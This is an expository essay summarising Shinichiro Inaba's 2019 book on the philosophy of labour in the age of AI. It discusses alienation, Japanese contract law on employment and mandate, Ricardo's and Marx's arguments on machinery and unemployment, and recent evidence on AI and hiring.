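# Shinichiro Inaba's "The Philosophy of Labor in the Age of AI" (2019)

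## The book and its account of labour and employment

*The Philosophy of Labor in the Age of AI* is a book by the Japanese social philosopher Shinichiro Inaba on whether artificial intelligence affects work the way earlier machines did. Kodansha published the 216-page book in September 2019 as number 711 in its Sensho Métier series. Inaba treats the fear that AI will take people's jobs as a recent form of an old fear about technology in general. To find out whether the recent form is different, he returns to the meaning of "labour" and goes on to consider the effect of AI on capitalism itself.

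Inaba was born in Tokyo in 1963 and graduated in social sciences from Hitotsubashi University. He did his doctoral coursework in economics at the University of Tokyo, taught in the economics faculty at Okayama University, and is now a professor at Meiji Gakuin University. The 2019 book has five chapters and an epilogue, and he published a companion volume on capitalism, *AI時代の資本主義の哲学*, in 2022. Chapter 1 covers modern ideas of labour, and chapter 2 covers the forms of employment. AI first appears in the headings in chapter 3, which is about machines and jobs. Inaba returns to Marx's theory of alienation in chapter 4 and looks for the real problem in the line between persons and things in chapter 5. The epilogue is about AI and capital.

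This account of the book is based on the National Diet Library's catalogue record for Inaba (2019), *AI時代の労働の哲学*, which includes a summary and the full list of headings. Where Inaba discusses a theory, the explanation below follows the theorist or a named commentator and does not represent Inaba's own assessment.

### What labour makes, and whose it is

Chapter 1 begins with Adam Smith, for whom labour matters because it makes a nation rich. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith describes a pin workshop where ten men divided about eighteen operations between them and made some 48,000 pins a day. An untrained man working alone could perhaps have made one, and certainly not twenty. Smith gives three reasons for the difference. Each worker gets faster at a single operation, nobody loses time changing jobs, and people who do one simple operation all day tend to invent a machine for it. His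 example of the third is a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy wanted to play with his friends, so he tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine, which then worked the valve for him.

This story is already about automation, because dividing the work had left the boy a task so simple that a piece of string could do it. Later in the same book, Smith wrote that someone who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations loses the habit of using his mind, and he wanted publicly supported schooling as a remedy.

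G. W. F. Hegel focused on how work affects the worker. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he imagines a master who consumes what a servant makes for him, and so leaves nothing of himself in the world. The servant has to hold back his own desire and shape things for someone else, but those things last, and in them he comes to see his own skill and independence. The master depends on the servant and never gains this awareness of himself. On this view, work forms the world and the self at the same time. But in the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel argued that the division of labour makes work more and more mechanical, until machines can take people's place.

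Karl Marx took up the idea that people form themselves through work and asked what happens when the work belongs to someone else. Imai (2023), in *マルクス解釈としての疎外論の発展*, a study of how scholars have read Marx on alienation, traces Marx's link to Hegel through Herbert Marcuse's 1932 interpretation. Hegel had described a movement, mainly of consciousness and knowledge, in which mind puts itself outside itself and then takes back what it has put there. Marx applied this idea to practical life, where people put themselves into the things they produce. If they can never take those things back, the movement remains incomplete.

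Alienation is the condition in which workers' products, activity, human capacities and relations to others become foreign to them. Marx set out these four aspects in his *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844.

- The product leaves the worker's hands and comes back as capital, an independent power over the person who made it.
- The activity is not the worker's own either. People do it under compulsion, for the sake of needs that lie outside it, and feel at home only when they are not working.
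- Human beings differ from other animals, Marx thought, in making their own life activity an object of will and consciousness. He called this their species-being. Wage labour turns it into a mere means of staying alive.
- People are estranged from one another, since a product that is foreign to the worker must belong to somebody else, who faces the worker as its master.

The fourth aspect is the least developed in that text. As Imai reads it, the argument centres on a single "I" and the things this "I" makes, which a vaguely drawn capitalist takes away. Marx gave other people a larger part in his notes on the economist James Mill, written between the first and second of the 1844 manuscripts. In the notes, two owners trade through money, and each comes to see the other only as the holder of something he wants. Here alienation lies in people's dealings with each other as well as in the workshop.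 Inaba seems to follow a similar path, since he discusses Marx under three headings in turn: alienated labour, production and communication, and the several layers of alienation.

Between the first and second of these he places John Locke, who wrote almost a century before Smith. The order makes sense if Locke supplies a premise that Marx's complaint appears to need, which is a reason for thinking that the product workers have lost was theirs. Locke gives the best-known reason in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Each person owns himself, and so owns his labour. When he mixes that labour with something nobody owns, by picking an apple or ploughing a field, the thing becomes his property, provided he leaves enough and as good for others.

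Locke also lists the turf that my servant has cut among the things that become "my" property, which has troubled his readers ever since. The master can own what the servant's labour was mixed with only if the servant has already handed over that labour. Locke allows a free man to sell another his service for a certain time in exchange for wages, though not to sell himself into slavery, because he does not have that kind of power over his own life. So the labour that creates property can itself be sold, and whoever buys it acquires whatever it creates.

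Hegel drew the same line for a different reason. He argued that a person can give someone else limited use of their abilities for a limited time, because the abilities then remain distinct from the person as a whole. Someone who sold all of their working time and everything they produced would be selling their personality. Marx quoted this passage in *Capital* and accepted it as a description of the wage contract. He argued that the worker sells labour power, the capacity to work, for a fixed period. The employer pays the market price of that capacity, receives work that is worth more, and keeps the surplus.

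Marx did not accept that the time limit protects the worker, and he disagreed with Locke and Hegel about fact as much as principle. They assume that work leaves the worker the same person as before. Marx argues that the capacity to work cannot be separated from the worker's body. During the hours sold, as Imai explains the argument, the employer divides the work, combines it with other people's and trains the worker to fit. Over the years the worker's abilities develop to suit the business and become less and less useful for anything else, so that after twenty years the worker is no longer quite the same person.

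Marx also reversed Locke's order of explanation. Locke starts from labour and derives a right to property, but Marx argued in 1844 that private property is the result of alienated labour. On this view, defending the worker's claim in Locke's terms appeals to the institution that needs explaining, and Marx did not want to give each worker individual ownership.

Imai thinks that selling labour does not always alienate the worker, and distinguishes externalisation, in which I treat my skill as a thing I can use and offer to others, from alienation, in which what I have handed over comes to rule me. The evidence includes an interview with a miner who had done dangerous and repetitive wage work and had been active in his union. He had never wanted to be anything but a miner. If anything in his working life counted as alienation, it came when protesting with his workmates had stopped making any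 difference. One miner's case proves little, but the distinction seems right. How much control a person hands over with their labour matters more than whether they sell it, and this depends on the terms of the sale.

### Employment, contract for work and mandate

Inaba opens chapter 2 with the Japanese legal terms *koyō* (employment), *ukeoi* (contract for work) and *inin* (mandate). All three are contracts in Japan's Civil Code, which the government publishes in English through Japanese Law Translation. In employment (Article 623), one party promises to work and the other promises to pay for it. In a contract for work (Article 632), one party promises to complete a piece of work and the other to pay for the outcome. In a mandate (Article 643), one party asks another to perform an act that changes legal rights (a "juridical act"), such as signing a lease, and the other accepts. Article 656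 extends the rules on mandate to other business that people entrust to one another, such as giving advice.

Nobushige Hozumi, one of the code's drafters, told the drafting commission in the 1890s that employment resembles a lease of labour and a contract for work resembles a sale of its result. Ashino (2018), in *「雇用」「請負」「委任」の境界と雇用契約規定の有用性*, traces the distinction to Roman law, where a hired worker followed the other party's instructions and that party bore the economic risk, while a contractor took no instructions and bore the risk himself. Mandate was separate because it was unpaid. Romans thought it an insult to hire a man of standing, so a doctor or an advocate gave his services freely and received a fee as thanks.

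Suppose a shipping company needs a program to issue its invoices, and a programmer expects to spend three months writing it. The going rate is 400,000 yen a month, or 1.2 million yen for the finished program. After two months, an outside service the program depends on shuts down permanently, through no fault of either side, and the project has to be abandoned.

If the company has hired the programmer by the month, it directs the work and can move the programmer from the invoices to the website. Pay for a period falls due when the period ends (Article 624), so the programmer has already earned 800,000 yen and will earn another 400,000 for the third month if still employed, and the company bears the whole loss. In return, the programmer must do the work in person and cannot send someone else without the company's consent (Article 625).

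Under a contract for work, the same project leaves the programmer with almost nothing. The programmer has decided how and when to write the program and with what tools, but the price was for a finished program, which does not exist. Under Article 634, if a separable part is done and benefits the company, such as a working address book, the programmer can charge in proportion to that benefit. The programmer would still have carried some risk after delivery. If the finished program had turned out faulty, the company could have demanded repairs, a lower price or damages, as long as it gave notice within a year of finding the fault. The company bears the risk of faults caused by its own materials or instructions, unless the programmer knew they were unsuitable and didn't say so (Articles 636 and 637).

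If the company instead retains the programmer as an adviser, at the same monthly rate, to recommend what kind of system to buy, the company sets the purpose and the programmer uses judgement in pursuing it. The adviser doesn't promise a result, but must act with the due care of a prudent manager (Article 644) and report whenever the client asks. When the service shuts down, the adviser keeps the 800,000 yen and the company bears the loss. But if the shutdown had been public knowledge for a year and the adviser had never checked, the adviser would be liable for the loss because it came from carelessness. Either side can end the arrangement at any time (Article 651), though a side that leaves at a bad moment without a compelling reason may have to pay damages. Under Article 648, the adviser receives no fee unless the parties agree on one, a rule that preserves the Roman idea of unpaid service.

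These are clear cases, but Japanese lawyers have never managed to keep the categories fully separate. According to Ashino, an earlier code of 1890 did not treat the work of doctors, lawyers and teachers as employment. Hozumi included it, arguing that industry had raised the standing of labour and that nobody need be ashamed of working for pay. Employment and paid mandate then covered much of the same work. The drafter Masaaki Tomii tried to separate them by limiting mandate to juridical acts, but then brought the other services back in through what is now Article 656. He admitted that a lawyer's work had elements of both.

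Later jurists disagreed about whether the employer's direction distinguishes employment from other contracts. Hideo Hatoyama wrote in 1916 that employees usually take orders and contractors usually do not, but that it is a mistake to use this as the test. Bunjiro Ishida made the employer's power of command a defining feature in 1937. After the war, Sakae Wagatsuma gave the reasoning that became standard. He argued that someone who promises a result, or the handling of a whole piece of business, can decide how to do it, whereas someone who promises only labour leaves its purpose open, so the person who uses the labour must have the right to arrange it. Ashino objects that this narrows the code's broad idea of employment to that of labour law, even though a contractor can be just as subordinate as an employee.

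The objection has force, because a freelance programmer with a single client who fixes the hours and checks every line bears a contractor's risk but has no more freedom than an employee. Under labour law, the name on the contract does not settle such a person's status. Osaka Prefecture's guide *労働契約* (2025) explains that a person counts as a worker if the facts as a whole, including how the work proceeds and whether the pay is in return for labour, show a relation of use and subordination. The distinction matters because only employees get the protection of labour law. Osaka Prefecture's *働き方の種類と考え方* warns that some people learn too late that what they took for employment was a contract for work. 戦 (2013), in *社会法判例研究(第59回)*, discusses a 2012 Osaka District Court case about a man who ran an IT business under its own trade name. A building company rented a warehouse and garage for him, and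 the two sides disagreed over whether the business was his or a division of the company. The court granted part of his claim for wages.

### Risk, the capitalist's labour and the machine

Inaba has a heading on risk and labour. The classic explanation of why the person who gives the orders also bears the loss is Frank Knight's, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Some risks are regular enough to insure against, but the risk that a new product won't sell is not. Knight argued that people who are confident of their judgement in such matters guarantee a fixed income to those who are not, and take whatever profit or loss remains. Hardly anyone would give that guarantee without control of the work. On this view, a wage is partly insurance, which the employee receives in return for following the employer's orders.

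The next heading is the capitalist's own labour, where it is hard to say how much of a profit is pay for work. Smith thought very little of it was, since in many large concerns a principal clerk does nearly all of the inspecting and directing, while the owner still expects a profit in proportion to the capital. Marx similarly noted that the conductor of an orchestra need not own the instruments. If directing is labour, an owner can hire someone to do it, and Japanese company law places directors under the rules on mandate. But an owner cannot hand over the claim on the profit and the exposure to loss to an employee and remain the owner. A machine able to direct work would therefore compete with managers but leave the owner's claim unchanged.

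Chapter 2 ends with two headings on theories of industrial society, a label for the mid-twentieth-century view that machinery and large organisations shape working life more than the form of ownership does. Clark Kerr and colleagues argued in *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960) that industrial countries, capitalist or communist, were growing alike for this reason. Robert Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), which is closer to Inaba's subject, compared American printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical workers, and found alienation at its worst on the car assembly line. It was milder in the largely automated chemical plants, where workers monitored a process and had some say in how they did so. If Blauner was right, more machinery does not always mean more alienation, and two people with identical employment contracts can relate to their work very differently.

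What a machine can replace still depends a good deal on the contract. A customer who pays for a finished program has no reason to care who or what wrote it. A contractor who uses AI to finish in a week keeps the time saved, at least until rivals with the same tools bid the price down, but has no work once customers can get the program directly from the machine. Under employment, the employer gets the saved time immediately, because the wage pays for the employee's time. When a machine takes over a task, the employer can give the employee a different one or end the job. *AI時代、私たちはどう働く* (2024), an issue of *Works* magazine on working in the age of AI, included a prediction that AI will replace work done under instruction and so speed up technological unemployment, the loss of work to machines. That may well be true of jobs that consist of a fixed list of instructions. But an employer who hires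 people partly to be able to change their instructions has a reason to keep them that a customer buying a result does not.

Mandate raises a different problem because it depends on somebody owing a duty of care. A machine may give better advice than a human adviser, but it cannot owe anyone a duty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal control of AI agents, starts from this gap. It argues that an agent is not a legal person and cannot enter an employment contract, yet somebody must still decide what it may do, when it must refer a matter to a superior and how its service ends. It proposes an "Agent Workforce Mandate", which the people responsible for the agent sign and to which the agent is not a party.

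The old distinctions reappear in proposals for delegating work to AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended delegation, in which an agent may break up a goal and pursue parts of it on its own. The narrow kind is close to a contract for work, with checks on the result and automatic penalties for breach, while the open-ended kind is closer to mandate. The same proposal calls for risk to fall equitably on human and AI participants. It is hard to see how an AI could bear a share of the risk, because an agent without property cannot lose any, and whoever deployed it pays the penalty. A firm that replaces its contractor with a machine saves the contractor's fee but takes on the contractor's risk, unless the machine's supplier agrees to bear it.

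## Machines, AI and the demand for workers

Inaba opens chapter 3 with the AI boom and its effects on the workplace. He then goes back to economics, describing machinery in a heading as an "old yet new problem". The other headings cover the imperfections of labour markets, physical and human capital, computers, and technical change that favours skill.

Economists call their standard answer to the old problem of machines replacing workers the compensation argument. According to this argument, when a machine puts people out of one job, its owner uses the wages saved to hire them for another. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the generation after Adam Smith, believed this for years and explained it most clearly when he abandoned part of it.

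### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition (1821) of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He begins with the view he used to hold. Suppose better machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people buy only twice as many. Half the workers have to leave the trade, but the owner of the capital that employed them still wants a return on it, so he hires people to make something else. Ricardo had thought there would always be other things to make because, as Smith had said, only our desire for food is limited by the stomach, and we can always want more clothes, houses and furniture. On this view, wages don't fall and everyone pays less for stockings.

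He then gives an example in which this fails. A capitalist who farms and makes other necessities has £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is fixed capital, in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is circulating capital, which he spends on wages and recovers when he sells the year's output. One year he has half of his workers build a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Building year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
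| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Output of necessities | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| New machine | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Nobody loses a job during the year the machine is built, because the previous year's output covers the wages. At the end of that year, the capitalist has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left to pay workers. At £13 a year per worker, he used to employ 1,000 people and can now employ 423.

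The capitalist is no poorer, since his buildings, machine and wage fund still add up to £20,000. The machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to cover £5,500 in wages and £2,000 in profit. Ricardo called the whole output the gross produce and the owner's part of it the net produce. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed the gross produce rises whenever the net produce does. Owners live on the net produce, but the number of people they can employ depends on the gross. The capitalist's profit is no higher than before, but he still has a reason to use the machine if it makes goods cheaper, because his £2,000 then buys more. The first person to use a new machine also earns extra profit until others copy it.

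The harm comes from how the capitalist pays for the machine. If he had saved the £7,500 out of profit, he would have had to save all his profit for nearly four years, but he could have gone on paying £13,000 in wages. Ricardo thought this was closer to what usually happens, because inventions arrive gradually and are mostly paid for with new savings. He expected a recovery even when the money came out of the wage fund, since cheaper goods make it easier for owners to save and hire again. But if the capitalist saved £1,000 a year and spent it all on wages, the fund would take seven and a half years to return to £13,000, which is a long wait for the 577 people without work.

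Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior accepted Ricardo's example and allowed only one other case in which machinery could lower wages in general, when a machine consumes more of the goods workers use than it produces. Ricardo had described a similar case, in which a farmer with a hundred men finds that he would get a better return by feeding the food of fifty of them to horses.

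### Marx's surplus population

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx replied to the compensation argument with the example of a carpet manufacturer who spends £3,000 a year on materials and £3,000 on 100 workers at £30 each. The manufacturer dismisses fifty of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery. Wages fall from half of his £6,000 to a quarter. He has no spare money to hire the fifty elsewhere, because he has put it into the machines.

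Making the machines creates work, but for fewer than fifty people at the same wage, because the £1,500 also has to cover the machine-maker's materials and profit. Meanwhile the fifty stop spending £1,500 a year on food and clothes, and some of the people who supplied them lose work too. Marx agreed that the fifty might find other jobs, but the money for those jobs would have to come from new capital, which would have funded jobs anyway.

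If wages stay at a quarter of the manufacturer's capital, he must double that capital to £12,000 before he can employ 100 workers again. Marx expected capital to grow but the share spent on wages to keep falling, so that the demand for workers would grow more slowly than capital. This produces what he called a relative surplus population, or industrial reserve army, of people whom employers do not currently need. Employers hire from it in good years and add to it in bad ones. It also holds down the wages of people who have jobs, since others are waiting to replace them.

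Cheap labour in turn gives employers less reason to buy machines. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, concludes that Marx did not think very high technological unemployment was likely under capitalism, because capitalists would find a use for such cheap workers. Liu also says that Ricardo thought technological unemployment very likely. This seems to overstate his view, given how much he expected from gradual invention and new savings.

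The compensation argument works in full only if three things happen fairly quickly. Owners must invest what they save on labour in businesses that hire, buyers must spend what they save on other goods made by people, and wages must settle at a level where employers want to hire everyone looking for work. In Ricardo's example, the investment condition fails because the capitalist pays for the machine out of the wage fund. The example also depends on wages not being able to fall far. The capitalist could still employ all 1,000 people at £5 10s. each, but Ricardo took wages to be close to what a family needed to live on. Marx also disputed the demand condition. His surplus population lasts only if mechanisation keeps pace with the growth of capital.

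There is little evidence so far that technology has permanently raised unemployment. The economist Hiroaki Miyamoto (2026), in *AIが進展すると人は仕事を失うのか*, reviews research that uses economic growth or productivity as a stand-in for technical progress. Early studies found no clear link with unemployment, and most later ones found that faster growth goes with lower unemployment. This is good evidence that new demand for workers offsets job losses over decades, but weaker evidence about what happened to the people who lost their jobs along the way.

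### Imperfect labour markets

In a perfect labour market, a new machine could lower wages but not cause unemployment, because everyone willing to work at the going rate would immediately find a job. Real markets adjust more slowly because employers may be unable or unwilling to cut pay, vacancies may be in another city or need different skills, and workers and employers have to spend time looking for each other.

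Unemployment can rise even when machines destroy jobs no faster than before, if people take longer to find new ones. The unemployment rate is steady when as many people lose jobs each month as find them. If a share s of people in work lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the rate settles at s/(s + f). With s at 1% and f at 24%, it is 4%. If retraining doubles the time people take to find work, f falls to 12% and unemployment rises to 7.7%.

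Technology can affect both numbers. In the theory of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which Miyamoto summarises, new technology drives firms with old equipment out of business, and their workers lose their jobs. Christopher Pissarides, by contrast, stressed that firms expecting higher productivity also expect more profit from each new worker, so they advertise more jobs and the unemployed find work sooner.

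Miyamoto's work with Noritaka Kudoh suggests that the balance can change suddenly. They argue that job losses and pay cuts may spread quickly once firms can replace people with machines easily enough, and they see signs in recent US data that this threshold has been falling. In other joint work they find that AI does less harm, and may do more good, where workers can easily change industry or occupation. People in Japan change employers relatively rarely, and those who leave a job often struggle to find another. If a worker's task disappears, a Japanese employer may well move them to different work, as an employment contract allows, but a worker who is let go has more to fear than one in a country where people change jobs often.

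### Skills as capital

Inaba next discusses physical and human capital. Physical capital is equipment such as looms and computers. Human capital, a term the economist Gary Becker popularized in the 1960s, means skills that people acquire at a cost and that later raise what they can earn. On this view, a loom and an apprenticeship are both investments. But a firm can own, sell or borrow against a loom, whereas it can only rent a weaver's skill, because the skill stays with the weaver.

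The difference matters when a machine makes an investment worthless. An investor can spread money over a hundred companies, so one obsolete factory does little damage. A translator who spent ten years learning the trade has most of that investment in a single skill and cannot sell the skill to somebody else. Becker also distinguished general skills, which are useful to many employers, from firm-specific skills, which are useful to only one. Someone who has spent twenty years building firm-specific skills has little to offer elsewhere if the firm automates the job.

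Machines do not reduce the value of every skill. Technical change is skill-biased when it raises the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. In the usual model, the two kinds of worker can partly replace each other, and firms pay each of them what an extra hour of their work adds to output. This gives

ln(wH/wL) = ((σ−1)/σ) ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

Here wH and wL are the hourly wages of skilled and unskilled workers, H and L are the hours they supply, AH and AL are their productivity with the current technology, and ln is the natural logarithm. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily firms can replace one kind of worker with the other. When skilled pay falls by 1% relative to unskilled pay, firms raise the ratio of skilled to unskilled hours by about σ%.

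Suppose σ is 2 and computers double the productivity of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, while H and L stay the same. The right-hand side rises by half of ln 2, or about 0.347. Since e^0.347 is about 1.41, the wage ratio rises by about 41%. A skilled worker who earned 1.5 times as much as an unskilled one now earns about 2.1 times as much. If schools and universities also double the ratio of skilled to unskilled hours, the last term subtracts the same 0.347 and the wage ratio does not change. Jan Tinbergen described this in the 1970s as a race between education and technology.

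The answer depends heavily on σ. In 1992, Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated it at about 1.4 for the United States, which would reduce the 41% rise to 22%. If σ were 0.5, the same doubling would halve the wage ratio, because firms would need fewer skilled hours for the same work and would have little use for the rest.

Liu reports the objections that pay also depends on how much power employers have over workers, and that better AI puts pressure on skilled workers too. The model is also limited because everyone in it has a job. When skilled workers become more productive in the model, unskilled pay rises as well, so it cannot represent a machine that simply takes over someone's work.

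Economists now tend to break jobs down into tasks, as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did. This makes a large difference to forecasts. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations and estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. In a later study, which Miyamoto also describes, researchers looked at the tasks that individual workers did. By their method, 9% of US jobs were at high risk, compared with 38% by the occupational method.

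Studies of AI inside a single occupation have often found that it helps less skilled workers most, the opposite of skill bias. In a US call centre that Miyamoto describes, staff handled about 15% more enquiries an hour when a chat assistant suggested replies, and the least experienced improved most. In Tokyo, a system that showed taxi drivers where to look for passengers cut the time they drove empty by about 7% on average. It raised the sales of inexperienced drivers by 14% and did little for veterans. *AI and Employment*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, explains this levelling as a natural result of giving everyone help from the same model.

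Whether firms will want more beginners depends on whether demand grows along with productivity, as with Ricardo's stockings. If each new call-centre worker can handle 15% more enquiries and customers send no more than before, the centre needs about 13% fewer new workers.

### Whether AI is different

The library summary of Inaba's book gives his question about AI and earlier mechanisation but not his answer. In chapter 4 he asks how far AI is really new, and he titles chapter 5 "So what is the problem?" This order suggests that he does not think the number of jobs is the main issue, but it is not enough to infer a forecast.

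AI may differ from earlier machines in a way that weakens the compensation argument. Steam engines replaced muscle and computers replaced calculation, as Miyamoto notes, and people could move to work that the machines could not do. Generative AI writes, researches and suggests ideas. In *AI失業は深刻化するか？*, Tomohiro Inoue (2025) argues that, unlike a steam engine, AI becomes more like a human as it improves. If a machine could learn each new job as quickly and cheaply as the old one, the capital freed from making stockings would buy more machines. Investment and demand could both be strong and still create few jobs for people. People might find work if they accepted low enough wages, but, as in Ricardo's example, those wages might not be enough to live on.

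Some jobs may stay with people because others want a person to do them. The economist Anton Korinek calls these "nostalgic jobs", and Miyamoto gives judges, teachers and clergy as examples. Such jobs would have to employ a great many people to make up for the loss of all other work.

### Hiring since 2022

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The study sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

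Total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

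The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Unlike Ricardo's capitalist, they mostly did not dismiss people, and young workers in these occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If they are right, AI is skill-biased in an unusual way, favouring experience over schooling.

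The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, and education explains a good deal of it. In firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs, and to 8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after also adjusting for interest rates and home working. But adjusting for education may hide part of AI's effect if AI is replacing exactly what graduates learn. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest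 rates peaked, which makes the rise in rates a less likely explanation.

In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They think the effect on total unemployment has been slight. AI seems likely to have affected entry-level hiring in some careers, though nobody has measured the effect precisely.

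The Japanese evidence looks different. Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, found that AI development came with no significant fall in total employment but a larger share of highly skilled workers. That fits the older idea of skill bias, although firms that develop AI may not be typical of those that only use it. Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI and Robots on Employment and Wages*, compared Japanese industries between 2009 and 2019, using a system of equations that lets investment in information technology, working hours and wages affect one another. More of this investment tended to reduce hours and hold down wages, but much less in industries whose jobs were hard to automate. Younger workers suffered less than older ones, the reverse of the recent American pattern, though the data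 end before generative AI arrived.

Job advertisements could easily mislead about AI's effect on the demand for workers. Vacancies at Japan's public job offices have fallen since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but Japan's Cabinet Office points out that fewer people now use those offices, which accounted for 24% of people starting jobs in 2013 and 16% in 2024.

Japanese graduates are still in demand. Of those who left university in March 2026 and wanted a job, 98.0% had one on 1 April, the same share as the year before. One possible reason is that firms have been slow to adopt AI. A survey by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training found that only 10.6% of workers were in firms using generative AI in mid-2024. Another possible reason, given by the economist Takuya Hoshino (2026) in *なぜAIが普及しても新卒採用は好調なのか？*, is that large Japanese firms hire graduates mainly to train them as future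 specialists and managers, and only in small part for the routine work they do at first. In Europe and America, firms hire for a particular job, so they have less reason to hire a beginner if AI takes over the entry-level work. Hoshino expects AI to threaten middle-aged employees more, since firms already feel they have too many of them.

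## Alienation, persons and things, and capital

In chapter 4, Inaba returns to alienation and takes up bureaucracy, fetishism and reification. Employment no longer appears in the headings, and the subject becomes people's relationships with machines and each other.

### Bureaucracy and fetishism

Max Weber gave the classic account of the link between capitalism and bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1922). A business has to work out in advance what a tax, a contract or a lawsuit will cost, so it needs officials and judges who treat like cases alike. Bureaucrats follow written rules, keep files, answer to a superior, and own neither their posts nor their equipment. Weber saw the same organisation in large private firms, and compared the official who does not own the office with the worker who does not own the factory. He described the ideal judge of such a system as an automaton that takes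 in the papers and the fee at the top and delivers the verdict at the bottom, along with reasons read from the legal code.

Marx's theory of fetishism explains how an economy made up of people can seem to run itself. In the first volume of *Capital*, he imagines twenty yards of linen exchanging for one coat. The weaver and the tailor work separately, and learn what their work is worth to others only when they sell their products. The exchange connects their work, but they see it as a fact about the goods, that a coat is worth twenty yards of linen. Marx called this fetishism, by analogy with religions whose followers make an object and then believe in its power.

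Reification is the process by which relations between people take the form of relations between things. In Marx's example, the power loom roughly halved the labour needed to turn yarn into cloth. English hand-loom weavers worked as long as before, but an hour of their work now produced half the value. Their pay fell without anyone deciding to cut it, because other people's use of power looms affected them through the price of cloth.

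Marx did not think people could escape fetishism by understanding it, because separate producers really are connected only through their goods. He compared his theory to the discovery of the gases in air, which left the air unchanged. He found the most extreme form of fetishism in money lent at interest. To someone who lends £100 and gets back £105, money seems to grow as a pear tree grows pears, because the work that pays for the extra £5 happens somewhere else.

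Language models can create a similar illusion. Nieto's *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* describes them as processing information statistically, without understanding, and as embodying people's own social relations. On this view, someone who credits an answer to the model alone is crediting a thing with the work of many writers. Horning's *The reified mind* draws on Georg Lukács, who combined Marx's idea with Weber's in 1923, and argues that capital ultimately puts every technology to the same purposes. If so, AI is not very new in the respect that matters most. But the theory of fetishism assumes that the thing has no powers of its own, and Inaba ends the chapter with a heading on whether AI is becoming "human". If a machine could act on its own judgement, treating it as an actor would be less of a mistake.

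### Is reification "not so bad"?

Inaba puts this question in a heading, and Marx gave part of the case for answering yes. He remarked that a medieval serf knew exactly how much of his labour went to his lord. Their relation was personal and clear, but the serf could not leave it. In his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx wrote that a connection through things was preferable to one based on blood ties or lordship. He called the result personal independence founded on dependence on things.

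Smith had already described how this independence came about. A great landowner with little to buy used his surplus to feed a thousand retainers, who had to obey him. Once he could spend it on luxuries, he provided only a small part of the income of each of many thousands of tradesmen, so none of them depended on him in particular. Georg Simmel made a similar point about rent in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). A peasant who owes his lord honey has to keep bees, but if he owes money, he can earn it in any way he likes. Bureaucratic rules can also protect people, since an applicant who meets the published conditions for a pension does not have to flatter anyone to get it.

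The strongest objection is that dependence on things puts people back under the orders of other people. The market has changed who the master is and how easily a worker can change masters, but a worker who leaves one employer still has to find another. The contract makes worker and employer equals, but the worker then spends the day doing what the employer says, and has more reason to obey when other jobs are harder to find. Unemployment benefits and unions make it safer to refuse an order, but people had to win these through political action because the market did not supply them.

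AI strengthens this objection. *Alienation and the AI-Driven Workplace* argues that people need explanations of how their workplace and economic institutions work to know what attitude to take towards them, and that AI tends to make such explanations harder to get. It holds that explanations have moral weight even against claims of fairness, so a fair but unexplained decision can still wrong someone. Weber's automaton at least gave reasons for its decisions. A warehouse worker who is fired under a rule about lateness can show that her train broke down and that the rule makes an exception for this. If she is fired because a model gave her a low score without explanation, she has no stated reason to dispute.

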